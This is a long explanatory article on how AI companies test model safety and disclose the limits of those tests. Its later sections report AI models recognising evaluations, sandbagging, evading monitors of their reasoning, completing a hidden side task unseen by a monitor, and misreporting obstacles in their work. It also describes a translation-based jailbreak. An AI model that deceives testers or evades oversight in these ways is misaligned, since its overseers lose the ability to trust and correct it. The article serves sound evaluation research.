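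By summer 2026, OpenAI was also testing conversations that develop over time. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the models that ChatGPT began using on 6 August, describes simulated users who talk about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance and react to the model's replies. These simulated users are adversarial, meaning they try to draw out bad replies.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, followed OpenAI's rules in 90.1% of its replies about self-harm, down from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model. OpenAI says the drop was statistically significant, but it saw no increase in such bad replies when it tried the new model on real users. The company promised to keep monitoring after the release and to investigate why the two results differed.

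This limitation statement is useful because OpenAI admits that two pieces of its own evidence conflict, but readers still can't tell which to believe. The trial with real users may show that the simulated users are unrealistic, or it may have included too few conversations about self-harm to reveal a difference. OpenAI doesn't say how long the trial lasted or how many people took part.

OpenAI ran its safety tests with the models at their lowest level of reasoning because most people use them that way. The scores don't cover the higher levels that paying users can choose with a slider.

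### Scoring a whole conversation

OpenAI calls the simulated conversations "extended" without giving a number of messages. The number matters because the score is a share of replies, not of conversations. If the model gave 20 replies in each conversation about self-harm, a score of 90.1% would mean an average of about two bad replies per conversation. If these fell at random, 88% of conversations would include at least one. If they all came from conversations in which every reply was bad, about 10% would.

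Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations that the company published on 13 November, describes a stricter method. It states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it". According to Business Standard, one AI model plays the user, and the model under test fails the entire conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate. With 20 replies per conversation, the two cases above would score about 12% and 90% under this method, although they score the same under OpenAI's.

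Anthropic's example is a user who wants help with a romance scam. The user says that a recently widowed relative is looking for a financially secure partner. Each question sounds harmless on its own, and only the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that a model "that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

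Five messages is still a short conversation, and a simulated user may not behave much like a real one. Many of these tests also use an AI model to grade the replies. Anthropic warns that such a grader may accept a dangerous answer because it includes a safety warning. If a developer doesn't compare the AI's grades with those of human experts, a high score may partly reflect the grader's mistakes.

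Anthropic's own earlier results show how much single-message tests can miss. In late 2025, Anthropic reported how its models responded to users who might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. On single messages with a clear sign of risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 98.6%. In longer conversations, Opus 4.1 scored 56% and Opus 4.5 scored 86%. A reader who saw only the single-message scores would have thought the older model almost as good as the newer one. The two tests used different situations, so length alone may not explain the lower scores in longer conversations.

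The company also had its models take over real conversations that earlier versions of Claude had begun. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of those about suicide and self-harm. In a similar test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, it corrected course in only 10%. These conversations had already gone wrong, so the result suggests that bad conversations are hard to correct, but it is weak evidence of how often the model flatters people in ordinary use.

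New models do not necessarily do better. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in child safety. It says it largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the models receive in Anthropic's own app. A company that builds a chatbot on one of these models writes its own instructions, so it can't assume the problems are solved in its chatbot.

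In September, Anthropic described the results for Mythos 5.1 as mixed. It summarised Claude Opus 5's results on user wellbeing, child safety and bias as comparable to those of Opus 4.8, so readers have to look up the earlier results to know how well Opus 5 did.

### Four weeks with real people

Long use is different from a long conversation. Someone who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes every evening may come to depend on it after a year without ever having a long conversation. Researchers have to follow real people to detect this, because simulated users have no friendships that could suffer.

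*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Before and after the four weeks, they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

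People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four measures. The voice versions seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence at first, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, particularly with the neutral voice.

The trial doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned each person a voice and topic at random, but not an amount of use, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Every group also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether participants would have been better off without one.

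Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, or about two and a half hours each over the four weeks. If none of the 981 had suffered a given serious harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 0.3%. That limit would apply only to four weeks of fairly light use by adults. Under the drug regulators' guideline on long-term medicines, participants in a trial this short would count towards the overall number of patients, but not towards the groups followed for six months or a year.

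Even so, the trial with MIT measured people's dependence, which the tests in system cards do not. For GPT-Live-1, a voice model, OpenAI reported that the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on difficult prompts. This suggests that the model more often says things that encourage dependence. To learn whether people actually become more dependent, OpenAI would need another trial like the one with MIT, preferably a longer one.

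| Test | Who plays the user | Stated length | Ages | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, difficult prompts | Examples based on real use | None | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| OpenAI, users under 18 | Difficult examples based on real use | None | One group | No breakdown |
| OpenAI, simulated conversations | Adversarial simulated users | "Extended" | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 volunteers | 28 days | Adults | English |

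### Tasks that take days

Companies increasingly use AI models for long tasks with little supervision. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, tries to find the longest task a model can complete.

METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, often by timing people who do it. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take much more or less time.

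METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to place it accurately. Only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model succeeded on three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR therefore wrote in May 2026 that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This is a good example of a limitation statement because readers learn exactly where the measurements become unreliable and why.

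Sixteen hours is two working days, so a business that gives a model three weeks of work is relying on behaviour well beyond the range METR can measure. METR's figure also covers only what a model is able to do, and a model that can finish a long task might still delete the wrong files along the way.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes separate tests for misbehaviour, which check whether its models get around restrictions, mislead users or take destructive actions. OpenAI says that it can't put a model in every possible environment, and that extending the tests to "longer interactions" is "an active focus". This tells readers that long tasks need more testing, but it would be more useful if OpenAI also said how long its longest current tests last.

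### What a test for teenagers supports

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading AI safety tests the way scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the result supports. OpenAI's new test for users under 18 is a good one to read this way.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol's answers met the company's stricter rules for teenagers, using difficult examples derived from real use of ChatGPT. The answers met the rules 97.1% of the time for sexual content, 86.5% for age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, and 80.8% for eating disorders.

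OpenAI tells readers not to treat the scores as rates in typical use, so the result does not mean that one in five teenagers who ask about dieting will get a harmful answer. OpenAI also ran these tests without the filters and other protections around the model, which may catch some of the harmful answers.

OpenAI treats everyone under 18 as one group, though a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old may need different answers. It doesn't say whether teenagers wrote any of the original messages. The stricter rules apply to users ChatGPT classifies as possibly under 18, but the card gives no figure for how often ChatGPT misclassifies teenagers as adults.

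OpenAI also does not report the number of examples, which would resolve an apparent contradiction. It claims gains over the previous models in two categories, but then says it found no statistically significant differences. OpenAI may have worded the second statement badly, or the test may have been too small to distinguish the gains from chance. The score for eating disorders rose by 17 percentage points from the June version of the previous model. If a rise that large could be due to chance, the test probably contained no more than about 50 examples, assuming that they were independent and that both models faced the same number. With 50 examples, the true score on similar prompts could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

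The phrase "child safety" can also mislead readers. One of Anthropic's system cards has a section under that heading, but Anthropic's child safety tests mainly concern requests that could help adults abuse or exploit children. A school can learn little from them about how the model treats a child who is using it. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use its own chatbot, but it lets other companies build products for them.

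### What a test in other languages supports

Safety training in English does not always carry over to other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% when the researchers could try each request in four of these languages. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figures are out of date, but they show why a safety score in English can't be assumed to apply to other languages.

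Google DeepMind's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports that the result of an automated "multilingual safety" test barely changed from the previous model. This supports the narrow claim that the new model's responses broke Google's rules about as often as the old model's, averaged across the languages tested. The card doesn't list those languages or give either model's rate of violations.

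If a model fails on 1% of requests in each of 19 languages and on 20% in a twentieth, its average failure rate across the 20 languages is about 2%. The headteacher in Lisbon would therefore need the figure for Portuguese.

She would also need to check what the test measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test of "multilingual factual honesty", or whether the model makes false statements in other languages. That is useful to know about a homework assistant, but a model that is accurate about Portuguese history could still explain how to make a poison.

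Bias tests are similarly limited by where their stereotypes come from. Anthropic uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The benchmark covers stereotypes that matter in English-speaking parts of the United States. A good score is therefore some evidence about prejudice against older Americans, for example, but very little about how the model would describe Brazilian or Angolan pupils in a Portuguese classroom.

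## What do AI reports say about failures that their tests could miss?

Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge in their 2026 reports that a model may recognise safety tests and behave better in them than it would elsewhere. Anthropic also says that its ways of measuring this problem are imperfect. The problem is harder to fix than a lack of safety results in Portuguese, which a developer can get by running its tests in that language. If the model recognises the tests, running them again would give the same misleading result.

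### Good behaviour in a fake company

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding model will misuse a password it finds. Testers invent a company, write some files for it and leave an administrator's password in one of them. If the model takes the company for a real one and ignores the password, the testers learn something about how it would behave at a real company. But the model may ignore the password because it has recognised the test, perhaps from every file having the same date, and the testers would see the same result.

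Evaluation awareness mainly affects alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends when it could do otherwise. Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says a model might sandbag because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, which would lower its score on a test that asks it to deceive someone. Anthropic says it might also hide an ability so that the company is more likely to release it or will monitor it less.

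In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on tests of mathematics and programming, because the model's training had rewarded success at similar tasks. Anthropic had not trained the model to do well or badly at sabotage, and it said sandbagging was harder to rule out on sabotage tests.

### How developers look for awareness

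The simplest method is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported in September 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the count is only a minimum.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. In 1,000 test scenarios, it mentions being tested in 130 and misbehaves in 10, so its failure rate appears to be 1%. If it also recognised 370 other tests without mentioning it, it misbehaved in 2% of the 500 it didn't recognise. If it recognised 820 others, it misbehaved in 20% of the remaining 50. Testers would record the same 130 mentions and 10 failures in both cases, so they couldn't tell from these counts which rate was correct.

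To check whether Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests without saying so, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, suppressed them and ran the tests again. The model mentioned testing much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out evaluation awareness as a partial explanation for the model's low rates of deception.

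By February 2026, the company was running most of its important alignment tests both with and without this kind of suppression. The comparison is useful, but it depends on finding the right patterns. If the model also recognises tests in some other way, suppressing these patterns will not prevent that. And if the same patterns make the model cautious in general, suppressing them could make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to testing.

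Developers can also make the tests more realistic. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model the instructions and tools that the company's own programmers use, and filtered out messages that looked artificial. It based some scenarios on real work inside the company, but used only paragraph-long descriptions of that work. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has since built scenarios from real internal transcripts. A model should recognise fewer of these tests as tests, but the developer still doesn't know how many it recognises.

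Nobody can independently check whether a model believed it was being tested. In a study on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic chose its main examples of misbehaviour from conversations in which the model did not say it was in a test, and acknowledged that this precaution was far from enough.

Training can also make test results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research trained a model called o3 to reason about rules against scheming before it acted. In tests, the share of cases where it withheld or distorted important information fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. The training may have made o3 more honest or better at recognising tests, and readers can't tell from these figures how much each contributed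 to the drop.

### What Anthropic conceded in February

Anthropic's February report covers all its models but focuses on Opus 4.6. The company called evaluation awareness "the biggest challenge we face in our alignment assessments" and admitted that many of its tests were recognisably unrealistic. It judged that the problem was adequately managed for a model as capable as Opus 4.6, partly because it had also observed the model in real use.

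Some of the most useful limitation statements in the report concern individual tests. One test was meant to show whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it. Anthropic's elicitation had clearly failed, and the company said it had no confidence in the results. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing, and it succeeded 18% of the time. Anthropic said this was not strong evidence and that the model might have done better with more elicitation. Readers can therefore ignore the first test and treat 18% as a minimum.

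Anthropic also tested its auditing methods by giving models hidden faults and checking whether the methods found them. In one exercise, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had planted in an older model. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. One of the three missed behaviours was a form of sandbagging that looked like ordinary weakness. Anthropic had since improved its methods but had not repeated all of these exercises on its most capable models, which it considered the most likely to escape detection.

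Because no single test could settle the question, Anthropic relied on four claims together:

- Its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous hidden goals, and similar earlier models had shown no signs of them.
- Its tests and its monitoring of real use had found no evidence of such goals.
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from these checks.
- The model was too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while people and software were watching it.

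Anthropic wrote that no single claim was enough to rule out dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. It was less confident about ruling out misbehaviour that appears only in particular situations, and assumed that the model might have some rare forms of it that nobody had found.

### A weaker argument from experience

The first of these claims depends on each model being similar to the last. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) said the model's gain in ability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gains between previous releases, so the company gave less weight to experience with earlier models. It separately considered whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security.

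Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought the errors posed little risk with Mythos Preview but showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". This statement is unusual because it concerns the company's own work, and readers can check the next report to see whether the standard improved.

In August, Anthropic published a second *Risk Report* (2026), which contains eight main claims and a limitations section. The table pairs four of the report's arguments with weaknesses the company acknowledges.

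| Line of argument | Acknowledged weakness |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to be good at acting or reasoning in secret | They may be better at it than Anthropic believes |
| Earlier models did not turn out to have severe, widespread misalignment | Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow |
| Alignment tests make such misalignment unlikely | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |
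| Monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm | Models may understand how people monitor them better than researchers believe |

Separate safety arguments give much stronger assurance if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a company has three arguments, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, all three will be wrong only one time in 1,000. But if a model that is good at hiding things would defeat all three, they could all be wrong as often as one time in ten.

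Anthropic's August claims are not fully independent. According to Mowshowitz in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company accepts that many of them would fail if the claim about secrecy were false. The evidence for that claim comes largely from tests, and a model that was good at secrecy might deliberately do badly on them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more broadly that neither capability tests nor exercises with deliberately faulty models strongly support a developer's claim that its assessment would have caught a serious problem. METR (2026) also saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment results for Opus 4.6. These criticisms suggest that Anthropic should put less confidence in the absence of bad findings, though they don't show that the models are misaligned.

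Anthropic lowered its confidence in August. According to Mowshowitz, the company wrote that its claims supported a rating of "very low" for the risk from misalignment, but that it had chosen "low" because of increased uncertainty. The higher rating is somewhat like a safety margin, but a reader can't tell how much extra risk it represents.

Anthropic also had recent evidence that its safeguards could fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for cybersecurity readers, highlights an eleven-month gap that the company had missed in a classifier, a program that screens conversations. The gap led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity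 tests because an outside testing environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discovered this only when it went back through its records.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other AI models to check this text for signs of bad intentions. A known weakness of this method is that models often leave out important information about why they did something. Anthropic argued in February that the text is still useful, because a model that needs many steps to work out a plan has to write most of them down.

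That argument fails if the text contains a hidden code. To check for one, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. If the model had relied on a code in the exact wording, it should then have solved fewer problems. It did just as well, which is decent evidence against a hidden code in mathematics. Anthropic expected the result to apply more widely, but this test covered only mathematics.

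In its card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the model's "monitorability", or how well others can follow what it is doing, had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

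OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi, the company wrote that the new model "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". The model was also better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The two findings are worse together, because developers often learn that a model has recognised a test by reading its reasoning, so less trustworthy reasoning also makes their count of recognised tests less reliable.

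The finding about awareness could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises more tests, or that it recognises the same number and mentions this more often, which would help the testers. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That may prove right, but a comparison between two models can't establish it.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. If the new model recognises that it is being tested more often than its predecessor did, it could behave worse in real use despite similar scores.

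The biology results were inconsistent. By Mowshowitz's account, scores on some of OpenAI's own tests fell slightly, while one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. The groups may also have measured different skills, or used too few questions to detect a small change. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, so OpenAI had to choose the model's safeguards without knowing which was right.

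### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

OpenAI tries to reduce this kind of doubt by running its capability tests with the model reasoning as hard as it can. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says it does this "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This is sensible, but as Barnett and Thiergart argued, a test gives only a lower bound, so no amount of testing will make a developer certain of a model's limits.

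A developer can decide in advance what to do when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It can apply stronger safeguards only after tests show that the model has crossed the threshold or, more cautiously, apply them unless tests show that it has not. Given the same inconclusive evidence, only the more cautious rule would lead the developer to add the safeguards.

The cautious rule can make sense even if the danger is improbable. Suppose the safeguards would cost a company $1 million in slower service and lost customers, but would prevent $50 million of harm if the model had crossed the threshold. Since 2% of $50 million is $1 million, the company should use the safeguards whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 2%, even if it is 95% sure that the model is below it.

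OpenAI used a rule of this kind for biology in 2025. Its system card, as recorded by the tracking site ConductAtlas, said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. In February 2026, OpenAI did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Treating a model as High means applying the safeguards for that level, whether or not OpenAI has established that the model reached it. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* likewise says OpenAI is "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

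On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the next level up in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. By early September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In this case, OpenAI used "cannot rule out" as a temporary position that allowed it to act while it collected better evidence.

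OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes the safeguards that followed, including stricter isolation of the model and monitoring of all its actions and reasoning. A limitation statement is much more useful when it leads to safeguards like these than when it is only a warning.

The cautious rule stops working at the highest threshold. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has no level above Critical, so if a later model might be far better at hacking than Astra, the framework has no further threshold for it to cross. The rule also depends on the thresholds staying the same. Anthropic's August report has sections on changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can have good reasons, but a company could also avoid having to say "cannot rule out" by raising a threshold.

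Developers with similar doubts can make different decisions. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer show it was below the threshold for stronger safeguards on autonomy. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The rule of three doesn't apply to this result, because the survey collected 16 opinions about one model, not 16 trials of it. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold, but called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that the threshold was difficult to rule out cleanly.

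Google DeepMind said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching several thresholds. A model approaching a threshold may still be below it, and the statement applies to Argon without the protections that ordinary users encounter.

### When the evidence is older than the model

Developers often cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because most of their evidence comes from written questions. A model may answer these questions well but be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. The best way to find out is to have novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help.

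*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants worked either with AI models or with only the internet on tasks that together resembled the laboratory work needed to produce a virus.

In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

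The interval matters more than the headline that AI made no significant difference, because it runs from a reduction of about a quarter in a novice's chance of success to more than a doubling. The trial is good evidence that AI models in the summer of 2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But it can't rule out that the models gave real help, and so few people finished the whole sequence that it provides little evidence about the rare novice who might succeed.

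The trial establishes even less about later models. It ended before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 or either version of Astra, and before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 or Mythos. Newer models may give better advice, and people may have become better at asking for it. Hong and colleagues put the date of the models in their title, an unusually prominent place for a limitation statement. A developer who cites the trial in a 2026 safety report should repeat that date and explain why the result would still hold.

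Reassuring results go out of date faster than worrying ones. If the trial had found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, that would still be strong evidence of danger a year later, because newer models are unlikely to be less capable. A finding that AI gave little or no help becomes weaker evidence with each new model. The same applies to Anthropic's exercises with deliberately faulty models, since a method that found the faults in an older model may miss them in a newer one that hides them better.

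Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. A new trial would help, but Hong and colleagues published their results about eight months after they started. At that pace, the models in the next trial would probably also be out of date by publication.

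## How complete are AI limitation statements when outsiders check them?

Outsiders who check the model cards of openly shared AI models find few specific limitation statements. The largest developers disclose much more, but none of three detailed reports from 2025 stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions. In 2026, METR read the private version of an Anthropic report, which contained a doubt that the company had left out of the public version.

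### Surveys of model cards

Most surveys of model cards use Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. For *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 cards from October 2022 for keywords showing which standard sections developers had filled in. Developers had described the training in 74.3% of the cards, but the limitations in only 17.4% and the evaluation in 15.4%. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

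Many of the limitations sections contained little information about the evidence. About nine in ten of the sections for the 100 most popular models included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production". When developers reported test results, they usually gave one overall score rather than separate results for subgroups.

Those cards date from before ChatGPT. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) graded 100 newer cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. The sample was small and the method differed from the earlier study's, so the figures don't show whether cards had improved since 2022.

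The 100 cards used 947 different section headings, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A reader looking for "limitations" could easily miss a relevant paragraph under another heading. Liang and colleagues may have missed some too in their keyword search, in which case 17.4% is slightly too low.

Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score the public documents for 50 AI models, with each score settled by majority vote. Child safety evaluations and deception tests were each worth up to 4 points per model, or 200 points in total. Developers lost 116 points for child safety and 148 for deception. Some of the large developers scored about 80% overall. But this system rewards developers for describing the tests they ran, so a developer could presumably score well for describing attempts to break its safeguards without mentioning that every attempt was in English.

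The most recent of these surveys covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had fields dedicated to safety. Those fields often contained only a disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content", with no test method, observed failure or description of the attacks that weaken the safeguards.

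Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety terms a model card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more of these terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Counting terms is a crude measure, because a developer might mention chemical weapons either to report a test or to admit that it hadn't run one. Still, if users were choosing models for their safety documentation, popular models would probably have more of it.

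Chae and colleagues found another gap that is particularly serious for open-weight models. Developers often build a model from an older one or train it on another model's answers, but they rarely disclose this in a standard way. A company that builds a homework assistant on such a model can't tell where the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests came from, so it can't tell whose safety tests are relevant.

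### A checklist for reporting tests

Surveys of this kind can show that a section exists, but not whether a specialist could use it to judge a safety claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a reporting standard for that purpose, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological abilities.

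STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test is meant to measure, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and the interpretation. No single test has to meet all 28, because some criteria apply only to tests graded by people and others only to tests graded by software.

Several of the criteria ask for what amounts to a limitation statement. The homework company could meet them with sentences like these.

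| What the developer should report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Which results would rule a capability in or out | "We treat a score below 20% on these chemistry questions as ruling out useful help." |
| The uncertainty and the number of runs | "The assistant scored 14% over five runs, with a 95% interval from 10% to 19%." |
| What would falsify the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance | "We would withdraw our conclusion if a chemist got usable instructions within a day. We registered this condition before testing." |
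| Notable disagreements about what the results mean | "Two of our seven reviewers thought the questions were too hard to reveal basic help." |

The criterion on ruling out concerns a single test, while the one on falsification concerns the developer's overall conclusion. If the developer sets the 20% limit in advance, it can't decide after seeing a score of 25% that 30% was the real limit. Outsiders can also use the falsification condition to decide what to try for themselves.

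When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the details.

The standard applies to the reporting, not the test itself. A developer that clearly described a bad test would score well, although its readers could at least see that the test was bad.

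### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately, then all three settled any differences. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

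All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral judges of what a report should contain. The companies had also published their reports before the standard existed. But these companies were already among the most open. Some others had published no report for their leading models, or too little to grade.

Of the 23 criteria that the researchers counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, even partly. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions about the model's abilities.

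The 16 is generous because it combines the best parts of all three reports. For any single test, Google met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria and Anthropic at most 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

Leaving out a sample question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic described a test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed would have made this clear while keeping the other 32 secret.

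Google showed how Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with older Gemini models on six tests, but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. A score well below the experts' would be a natural reason to rule out a danger, but Google's results included no such score.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, but each left out something that another reported. Google gave confidence intervals but no experts' scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

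### How two models both scored 59%

OpenAI's results on the virology test show how a correct score can mislead. OpenAI gave o3 and an older model, o1, a version in which they had to pick one correct answer from a list. Both scored 59%, which suggests o3 was no better at this kind of work.

SecureBio, which created the test, later tried both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer. On this version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, about a quarter higher.

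The harder version can separate the models because small differences in accuracy compound across statements. Suppose each question lists five statements, and a model gets credit only if it judges all five correctly. If mistakes are independent, a model that judges 81% of statements correctly will answer 0.81⁵, or about 35%, of the questions correctly, while one that judges 85% correctly will answer 0.85⁵, or about 44%. A difference of 4 percentage points per statement becomes a difference of about 9 per question. The easier version requires picking only one correct answer, so both models may already have been near the highest score it could usefully measure.

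OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so the company wasn't hiding a worse result. The early version also had slightly different questions. But few readers would know that the format could conceal progress. A useful limitation statement would have warned them that equal scores on the easier version might not mean equal ability.

### Why should a score mean that a model is safe?

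A report can describe a test perfectly without explaining why the result is reassuring. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that this was the main fault in the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He runs AI Lab Watch, a website about the safety practices of AI companies.

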